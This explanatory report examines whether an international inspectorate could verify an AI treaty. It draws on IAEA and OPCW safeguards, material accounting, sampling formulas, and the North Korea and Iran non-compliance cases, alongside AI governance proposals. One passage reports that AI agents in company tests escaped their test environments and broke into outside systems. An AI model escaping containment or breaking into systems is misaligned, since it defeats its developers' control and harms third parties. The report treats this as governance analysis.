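# Could an international agency inspect for compliance with an AI treaty and resolve violations?

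## What a treaty inspectorate does and why one is proposed for AI

A treaty inspectorate is the standing staff of an international body who visit sites in member states to check that governments are keeping an agreement. The best-known examples deal with weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which began work in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from reactors and laboratories to bombs, through a system called safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

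Since 2023, company heads, researchers and, more recently, heads of government have proposed an inspectorate for the most advanced artificial intelligence. No existing AI treaty provides for inspections. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but its parties only report to one another on what they have done to carry it out.

### How a treaty body works

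Governments that join a treaty of this kind usually act through three bodies. All the members meet in a conference, usually once a year, to pass the budget and set general policy. A smaller group of states meets more often and handles compliance disputes. At the OPCW this group is the 41-member Executive Council, and at the IAEA it is the 35-member Board of Governors. A technical secretariat, made up of a director-general and permanent staff, including inspectors, does the daily work.

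The work runs in a cycle:

1. Each state sends the secretariat a declaration, a list of the sites, materials and activities that the treaty covers.
2. Staff at headquarters compare the declaration with earlier ones and with whatever else they know, such as trade figures.
3. Inspectors travel to declared sites. Most of these trips are routine inspections, scheduled or random visits that imply no accusation. The inspectors count, weigh, take samples, read logs and look at the seals and cameras they left behind last time.
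4. They write a report, and the secretariat asks the state to explain anything that does not fit. The explanation can be as dull as a bookkeeping error.
5. If the explanation does not satisfy the secretariat, the director-general can take the matter to the council. The governments there can adopt a finding of non-compliance, a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations.

So technical staff gather the evidence, but diplomats acting on instructions from their governments decide whether it shows a violation. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the IAEA has no authority to intervene directly, and that both it and the OPCW rely largely on the UN Security Council and individual governments for enforcement. Five states can veto Security Council action, so a government friendly with one of them has some protection however strong the inspectors' evidence is.

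### Checking what is declared and finding what is not

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its treaty obligations. Inspectors have to check that a state's declarations are true, for example that the material in a store matches the recorded amount, or that a pesticide plant makes only pesticide. They also have to find out whether the state has left anything out of its declarations.

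A hypothetical example shows how different these jobs are. Suppose a state declares 50 data centres and does something forbidden in one of them all year round. If inspectors visit 10 of the 50 at random each year, they have a one in five chance of visiting that one in any given year, and about a two in three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of visiting it at least once in five years. More inspectors would raise these chances. But if the state does the forbidden thing in a 51st building that it never declared, routine inspection has no chance of finding it, however many inspectors the agency hires.

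To find undeclared sites, analysts study satellite pictures, compare one country's export records with another's declared imports, and follow up tips from employees and defectors. Governments contribute findings from their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, known in arms control as national technical means. If suspicion is strong enough, some treaties allow a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspected site at another party's request. States are unlikely to agree to that without some protection for military and commercial secrets, so negotiators have developed managed access, rules that let the host cover a machine or switch off a screen as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

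### Chips, data centres and training runs

The AI systems at issue are large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in a training run, in which computers feed the network enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights after each batch to improve the output. A large run takes weeks or months and produces a file containing the weights. Anyone with a copy of this file and enough computers can use the model. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that a developer who has lost control of the weights cannot recall them.

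Training at this scale needs many thousands of specialised chips, which companies house in data centres. Chips differ in speed, so analysts express a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a chip from the American firm NVIDIA.

The size of a training run has its own measure, FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the total count of arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

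FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

where a token is a word or piece of a word. A network with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. The same arithmetic works backwards. Someone who knows how many chips a building holds and how long they ran can put an upper limit on the training that took place there, without having seen any of the software. This is why proposals for AI treaties so often write their thresholds in FLOP.

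Advanced AI also depends on chips and data centres that can be tracked, as Andrea Miotti described in Persuasion in June 2026. Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. Large data centres draw as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images; the Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti concedes that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could, within a few years, shrink the necessary resources until monitoring no longer works. China is also trying to build its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott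 Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), thinks it is "probably many years behind".

### From OpenAI's statement to the leaders' call

The phrase "IAEA for AI" goes back largely to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had already raised the idea at a US Senate hearing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, before three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a system. Tracking computing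 power and energy use would help make this workable. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

This differs considerably from what the IAEA does. The agency's inspectors verify promises that governments have made about nuclear material, and its safety standards for power stations are mostly advisory. The three authors had in mind a regulator that would oversee developers but let them keep building. They thought stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, since it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. Miotti starts from much the same observation, that large-scale computing is traceable, but argues for prohibition. People who call for an IAEA for AI may therefore want quite different treaties.

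The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but did not recommend an agency. It thought a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. The panel and the dialogue now exist. In July 2026, Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, complained that all this work deals with the effects of AI and none of it with the laboratories where companies make it, and that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. He would begin by setting up a small UN evaluation unit and inviting the laboratories to give it the voluntary access they already give British and American government testers.

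Accascina thinks the nuclear precedent makes an agency more plausible. In 1953 two rival powers held nearly all the nuclear capability and an inspectorate looked politically impossible, yet the IAEA opened four years later. Wasil is more cautious, because states founded the IAEA after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger clear, whereas experts still dispute if and when advanced AI will threaten international security. Another difficulty is that the duty to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards, which came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, binds only the states without nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow never had to open their weapons plants to the agency. An AI inspectorate that similarly exempted the United States and China would fail to serve most of its purpose.

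Detailed drafts have come from outside government. The fullest one published is the 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Governments took up the subject seriously in 2026, after a series of incidents. In July, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI software; Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models during tests. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to work with other states on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, an opinion piece in Berliner Zeitung, argues that such appeals go to governments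 because no company or country can stop alone, so a pause would be workable and fair only if it bound everyone and others could check compliance. By mid-September, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all called for a slower pace.

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, published a joint appeal. The text, published in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This is the most official backing the idea has had, but the wording is careful, since "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or merely agreeing on test methods. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for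 global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had backed it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

OpenAI itself seems less sure than it was. In October 2026, Altman described three possible futures to his staff, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a report in The Information based on unnamed sources. The futures were an IAEA-style body, a merger of the big laboratories into one international organization, and a single company gaining control of everyone's computing power. OpenAI had not yet decided which to support.

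### The political position in late 2026

The American government opposes a new agency. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Earlier that month, a White House official had said that the United States would press the G20 countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The administration has accepted self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

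The United States and China have so far done little more than talk about AI. In late September the two governments announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions. Bessent's aims, listed in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, include sharing good practice in testing advanced models. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes, neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Unlike the cycle described above, the agreement includes no declarations or inspections and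 gives no one the job of making findings.

The mood may not last either. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips in the week of the summit. Guo Shan, an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over NVIDIA chips that allegedly reached China. Around the same time, though, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

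Britain hopes to broker a wider agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament on 30 November that his government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester" charter, under which developers would report incidents and independent experts would evaluate models. The charter remains a British proposal and would not halt development, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

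No AI inspectorate exists to study, so the weapons treaties are the closest thing to a test. Three questions apply to each of them and to any draft AI treaty. How does the inspectorate get its inspectors, instruments, money and legal right to enter a site? Does it regulate governments, companies, materials or machines? When inspectors find an apparent violation, who decides whether it is one, how quickly, and what can anyone do about a state that refuses to correct it?

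## Nuclear safeguards: how the IAEA counts material and looks for hidden sites

The IAEA's right to enter a site comes from the comprehensive safeguards agreement that each state without nuclear weapons concludes with it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the agency undertakes to verify that none of it goes into weapons. The companies that run reactors and fuel plants are not parties to the agreement. Their government must keep national accounts of nuclear material, using figures it collects from them, and the IAEA checks those figures, partly by taking its own measurements.

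The IAEA mainly tracks uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise this share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for bombs. Uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, so inspectors concentrate on these.

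### A year at a fuel plant

Suppose a company builds a plant that turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel. Before any plutonium arrives, the government must send the IAEA the plant's design information, which covers the layout, the material's route through the plant and how the operator measures the material. Inspectors can visit to check the design information against the building. The agency then divides the plant into material balance areas, zones in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It also agrees with the government on strategic points, where inspectors may take measurements or install equipment. On routine visits, inspectors can access only these points and the plant's records.

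Once the plant is running, the government reports each change in the inventory to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Inspectors visit periodically to compare these reports with the operator's records and to measure some of the material.

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. After measuring the contents of a store, an inspector can close the door with a seal that shows signs of tampering if anyone opens it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors don't have to repeat the measurement. The agency uses cameras in places that operators have to enter, such as the hall above a spent fuel pond. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

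Usually once a year, the operator stops production, cleans out the machinery and measures everything on the premises. The result is an itemised list. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that it gives the type, quantity, location and form of the material. Inspectors check a sample of the items, and the agency can then close the accounts:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

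If the plant began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 3,100 kg and shipped 3,000 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 597 kg, the missing 3 kg may not have left the plant, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and powder sticks to the insides of pipes. The agency therefore has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. Discrepancies can be much larger. In 1994 it emerged that around 70 kg of plutonium had built up as residue inside a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, and the operator needed more than two years to recover and measure most of it.

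### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The model agreement's objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The agreement contains no figures for "timely" or "significant", so the IAEA set them itself.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material needed to make one nuclear explosive, including an allowance for losses in manufacture. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Some weapons specialists think both thresholds are too high because a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less.

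The timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components:

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | Three months to a year | One year |

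These goals set the basic inspection schedule. Where a site holds at least one significant quantity, inspectors aim to verify the material once per goal period, which means monthly at the plutonium fuel plant, quarterly at a spent fuel pond and annually at a store of fresh low-enriched fuel. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal because a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. The agency relaxes the schedule for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activities, and replaces some scheduled visits with random ones.

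States also negotiated ceilings on the agency's work. The model agreement measures material in effective kilograms. For plutonium these are ordinary kilograms, and for uranium enriched to 1% or more they are the weight times the square of the enrichment. So 100 kg of uranium at 60% counts as 36 effective kilograms, and 100 kg at 4% counts as only 0.16. A site with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. A larger reactor gets at most 50 person-days of inspection, one person-day being up to eight hours on site. For plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched to more than 5%, the annual ceiling is

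30 × √E person-days

where E is the stock or the yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The ceiling never falls below 450 person-days. The fuel plant in the example, with a throughput of 3,000 kg, could receive up to about 1,640 person-days, which is between five and six inspectors working there full time. Because of the square root, a plant four times as large gets only twice the inspection.

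Accounting works worst at very large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the annual balance has a standard error of 1% of throughput, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the agency accepts false alarms in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, the annual accounts alone would give it a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss were at least about 260 kg (3.3 standard errors). At such plants, inspectors draw up balances more often, work on site around the clock, and depend heavily on cameras and on instruments in the pipework.

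### How many items to check

A store may hold a thousand cans of plutonium powder, and measuring every can thoroughly would take weeks. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample, large enough that they will probably find at least one falsified can if the state has removed a significant quantity.

Let N be the number of cans, D the number that the state has falsified, n the number that the inspectors check, and b the chance they accept of missing every falsified can. A given falsified can lands in the sample with probability n/N, and stays out of it with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all D of them stay out is about

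(1 − n/N)^D

This is an approximation, because each falsified can outside the sample leaves slightly less room there for the next one. Setting the expression equal to b and taking the D-th root gives 1 − n/N = b^(1/D), and therefore

n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

The value of D depends on the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. If each can holds 0.8 kg, a state has to empty ten cans to obtain that much, so D = 10. With N = 1,000 and b = 0.1, 0.1^(1/10) is about 0.794, so n is about 1,000 × 0.206, or 206 cans. (An exact count gives 205.) For a 50% chance of detection, inspectors would need to open only 67 cans. To find a single falsified can with 90% probability, they would have to open 900. The sample also grows in proportion to the total number of cans, so if ten cans out of 10,000 were falsified, inspectors would need to open about 2,060 for the same 90% chance.

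A careful thief would take a little powder from many cans rather than emptying whole ones. Taking a tenth from each of 100 cans also yields 8 kg. In that case D = 100 and inspectors need to check only 23 cans, but their instruments must be able to detect a 10% shortfall. If the thief takes 1% from all 1,000 cans, inspectors need to test only three by the same formula, but each needs a laboratory analysis accurate to well under 1%. So inspectors usually check many items quickly with a hand-held detector, weigh and measure a smaller number, and send a few samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna.

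The rule works only if the inspectors choose cans at random and the operator cannot swap them during the check. It also applies only to items on the list. It would apply equally to a list of AI chips in a data centre. Krawec suggests such a list as a counterpart to the plant's inventory, but considers it hardly feasible until some authority can demand one.

### The annual conclusion

Around once a year, analysts in Vienna evaluate each state as a whole. Krawec says they compare what the state has reported, what inspectors have found, and other information such as news, scientific articles, trade data and tips from other governments. Their database searches the web for nuclear keywords, takes in new material twice a day and labels each item by country and facility. An analyst then confirms or discards each item by hand. The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in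 2025, according to Xinhua.

If everything is consistent, the agency concludes that the state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The state could still have material that it never declared.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year in the 1980s and found no diversion. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb. Some of this work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, which inspectors could not routinely enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. Iraq was also building plants at separate sites to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that most Western analysts thought obsolete.

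The programme came to light after the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA and a special UN commission authority to go anywhere in Iraq. With American satellite pictures and information from a defector, inspectors uncovered most of the enrichment programme within months. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away. In September, Iraqi officials trapped a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents on weapon design.

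Better accounting at Tuwaitha would hardly have exposed the electromagnetic plants, which used material and equipment outside the accounts. It might have mattered after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, when the government also began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded research reactor fuel. Inspections were about six months apart, so the agency might have noticed too late.

The agency already had one power to look beyond declared sites, the special inspection. Under the model agreement, it may request one if the state's information and explanations are inadequate. It must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to get access to additional places. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to comply. The Board confirmed in 1992 that special inspections could extend to undeclared sites, and North Korea refused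 one the following year. Requesting a special inspection amounts to accusing the state, and the agency has hardly ever done it.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their original safeguards agreement. It requires a state to declare more and lets inspectors go to more places.

| | Comprehensive agreement | With the Additional Protocol |
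|---|---|---|
| The state's declarations | Nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, factories for specialised equipment, exports of that equipment, every building on a nuclear site, and plans for the next ten years |
| Access on a declared site | Strategic points, on routine inspections | Any place on the site |
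| Access elsewhere | Special inspections, with the state's agreement | Other declared locations, and any place the agency specifies for environmental sampling |
| Notice | 24 hours or a week for most routine visits; some without notice | 24 hours; two hours or less for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

Environmental sampling makes short visits worthwhile. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can show that someone has enriched uranium nearby. Enrichment leaves these particles even in a clean building, and removing all of them is difficult.

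The wider declarations can also lead governments to examine their own laboratories. In 2004, as South Korea prepared its first declarations under the Protocol, its government disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, about 200 milligrams, in 2000. The scientists had not reported the work, and routine accounting had not revealed it.

The Protocol's text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives the agency narrower rights than the snap inspections anywhere that news reports often describe. The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It must give written reasons for a visit, keep to working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and normally let the state explain an inconsistency before asking for access. At an undeclared place, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples. If the samples don't settle the question, inspectors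 may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access to such a place must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

The Protocol also gives states the right to restrict inspectors' access ("managed access") to protect trade secrets and knowledge that would help others build weapons, as long as inspectors can still establish that no undeclared material or activity is present.

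With the Protocol in force, the agency can work towards the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, though this takes years. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency reached this conclusion for 75 states in its report on 2025, while 63 others with both agreements were still under evaluation. Even the broader conclusion is a judgement based on the available evidence. Outsiders have revealed some hidden sites. In 2002, for example, an exile group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz.

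### States without the Protocol

The Protocol is voluntary. According to the agency's Safeguards Statement for 2025, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, of which 138 also had Additional Protocols and 44 did not. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to adopt it. Brazil objects to further duties for states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and Egypt points to Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran began applying the Protocol in 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers and stopped in 2021.

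Saudi Arabia is the most important new case. In July 2026 it reached an agreement with the United States that would allow it to enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agreement does not commit Saudi Arabia to the Protocol. Groups such as the Arms Control Association criticised the omission. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, called the Protocol the "ideal setup" but said that a separate agreement between the agency and Riyadh would give inspectors similar powers over enrichment, reprocessing and uranium conversion, the chemical step before enrichment. He did not explain the details. These powers would help inspectors watch a declared enrichment plant closely, but it is unclear whether they would also let inspectors visit undeclared sites, which were the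 reason the Protocol was created.

Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the ordinary safeguards procedures. Under the original version, the IAEA notes, a state does not have to send an initial report, and the agency cannot exercise its right to verify anything in the country. The Board revised the text in 2005, but 11 states still had the old version at the end of 2025, and the agency drew no conclusion for them.

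The nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) have much lighter duties. They offer facilities for inspection voluntarily, can later withdraw material from safeguards, and each decide which measures of the Protocol to accept. The agency's 2025 conclusion for them covers only the material under safeguards in selected facilities. India and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept inspections of particular items and plants.

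States with a comprehensive agreement also have one lawful way to take material out of safeguards, which is to use it for a military purpose other than explosives, in practice for submarine reactors. The state has to agree on an arrangement with the agency and tell it how much material it is taking out, but the agency gets no classified information about the vessel. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, is negotiating such an arrangement, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026).

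### Inspectors and money

The IAEA does this work with a fairly small staff. In the early 2020s it had around 280 safeguards inspectors, along with several hundred analysts, technicians and support staff. Its regular safeguards budget was about €150 million a year, or little more than €100,000 for each of some 1,300 sites. The money comes mainly from compulsory contributions by member states, and some governments also pay for equipment, research and training through support programmes. Each state pays for its own record-keeping and reporting, while the agency pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request.

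The IAEA's workload is growing faster than its number of visits. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verifications in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, at more than 1,400. These figures are rounded, and the interruption of work in Iran may explain some of the drop, but Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, has complained of financial strain. In *Viewpoint*, Madden (2026), an evaluator in the department, encourages designers to save effort by planning for inspections before a plant is built, since adding cameras or measuring points to a finished one can be expensive.

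Governments can refuse individual inspectors. Under the model agreement, the director-general sends the state each candidate's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts the person. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that has not responded after three months is treated as having accepted. The state must also issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. Government representatives may accompany inspectors on site as long as they do not delay the inspectors.

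A state can also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later, without giving a reason. The agency then has to propose someone else, who may know the country's plants less well. The rule lets a government keep out anyone it suspects of spying, but it also lets it remove an inspector who has become too knowledgeable. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director-general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors.

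## Nuclear violations: what followed the findings against North Korea and Iran

When inspectors conclude that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute lays down the route:

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. The Board votes on whether a violation has occurred. A simple majority is enough, and no government has a veto. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it immediately.
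3. The Board reports the violation to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
4. The Security Council decides what to do about it. A binding decision takes nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains.

The agency's own penalties are mild. If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can stop technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every country.

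The Statute requires the Board to report violations, but it doesn't define non-compliance or set a deadline. In 2004 the Board expressed serious concern about South Korea's undeclared laser experiments but made no finding of non-compliance. Under safeguards agreements, the Board can also report a state when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, so inspectors do not have to prove that the state is building a bomb.

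Between 1991 and 2011 the Board found six countries in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya were easy cases because, unlike North Korea and Iran, they wanted to cooperate. A new Romanian government had asked inspectors to look into its predecessor's secret work, and Libya had already agreed with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programme.

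### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. The following month it declared about 90 grams of plutonium. It said its scientists had separated all of this in 1990, in one experiment with damaged fuel rods at the Yongbyon research centre. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste to check this account.

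Laboratories can tell when someone last purified a sample of plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

2^(t/14.3) − 1

or 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The samples from Yongbyon had several different ages, which pointed to at least three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste did not match those in the declared plutonium either. North Korea had evidently separated more than it admitted, but the laboratories could not say whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

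Inspecting two undeclared sites nearby might have settled the question. American satellite pictures suggested that the sites held waste from the reprocessing plant and that workers had tried to disguise them. In February 1993 the director-general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, calling the sites military, and in March announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

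Inspectors still could not enter the two sites. In the spring of 1994 the operators of the Yongbyon reactor unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods and would not let inspectors select any to set aside for later measurement. The rods' positions in the core could have shown how long each had been there, and therefore whether North Korea had secretly removed an earlier load of fuel, but the operators mixed up the rods and most of that evidence was lost. The Board stopped most technical assistance to North Korea in June, and North Korea left the IAEA. The American government was considering an attack on Yongbyon when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the programme.

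The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea would shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant, and IAEA inspectors would stay at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. In return, it would get heavy fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. But it did not have to clear up the 1992 discrepancy until a "significant portion" of the new reactor project was complete, and construction never got that far. The freeze kept the 8,000 rods, which held about 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, in canisters under the agency's watch for eight years.

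In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of working secretly on uranium enrichment. The inspectors at the frozen plants could not see such work. Oil deliveries stopped, and in December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, and the Council took no action. North Korea then reprocessed the rods.

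North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the nuclear programme five days later, 13 years after the IAEA Board's finding. Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. The IAEA now monitors the programme largely through satellite images. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in November 2026 that the exterior of a new extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant was finished, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. Enforcement of the sanctions has also weakened, since Russia in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them.

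### Iran and the 2015 deal

Inspectors first visited the enrichment plant at Natanz in February 2003, six months after the exile group's announcement. Building it in secret had not clearly broken the rules. According to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the version of the rules that Iran then applied normally required a state to send design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran later accepted a stricter version, which requires the information as soon as a government decides to build, but stopped applying it in 2021.

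Over the following months, though, inspectors found violations. Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it, had used uranium gas to test centrifuges (spinning machines that enrich uranium), and had separated a little plutonium. Most of the highly enriched uranium particles that inspectors found on Iranian equipment had a more innocent explanation, having arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan.

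The director-general listed the breaches in November 2003. The Board delayed a formal finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated, and for a time Iran suspended enrichment and applied the Additional Protocol. In August 2005 Iran restarted uranium conversion. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, this time with Russia and China voting in favour. Iran then stopped applying the Protocol and resumed enrichment.

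The UN Security Council ordered Iran to halt enrichment and, when it didn't, adopted a series of sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2010. Iran kept adding centrifuges, going from a few hundred at the end of 2006 to around 19,000 by 2013. American and European restrictions on its oil sales and banks went well beyond the UN sanctions and did more economic damage. Throughout these years, inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and reported their contents every quarter, so negotiators had reliable figures to bargain over.

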